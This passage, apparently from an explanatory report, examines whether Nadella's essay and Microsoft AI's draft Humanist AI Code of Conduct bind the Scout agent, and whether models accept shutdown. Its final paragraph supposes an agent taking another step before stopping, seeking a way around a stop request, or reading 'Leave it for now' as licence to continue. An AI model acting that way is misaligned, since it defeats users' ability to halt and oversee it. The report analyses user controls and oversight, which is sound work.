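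Nadella's essay sets out principles for the industry. It doesn't name Scout or Autopilot or commit Microsoft to a date, so it doesn't bind Scout. Riley describes it as the thinking behind the October controls, so it seems to influence what Microsoft builds. A customer who wants records that nobody can alter, or a guaranteed way to stop the agent, still needs to find that promise in the product's documentation or a contract.

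### The draft code on accepting shutdown

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September, would require the company's models to accept being shut down. It sets limits on the behaviour of the MAI models, which Microsoft develops in-house (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

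The code doesn't currently bind Scout either. It is a draft that covers only Microsoft's own future models. Both the preview and Copilot can also use other companies' models, and Spataro writes that Copilot's "Auto" setting chooses a model for each task. If Autopilot works the same way, its user may not know which company's model is working on a goal or which rules that company trained it to follow.

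A model that reliably accepts shutdown would still be valuable, especially in a product like the preview, where the user stops the agent by asking. It would be less likely to take another step before stopping or look for a way around the request. But training doesn't guarantee behaviour, and a model that accepts shutdown in principle may still misread "Leave it for now" as permission to continue with something else. "Stop all work on this task and send nothing" is safer, and the user should then check Sent Items to confirm that Scout complied.
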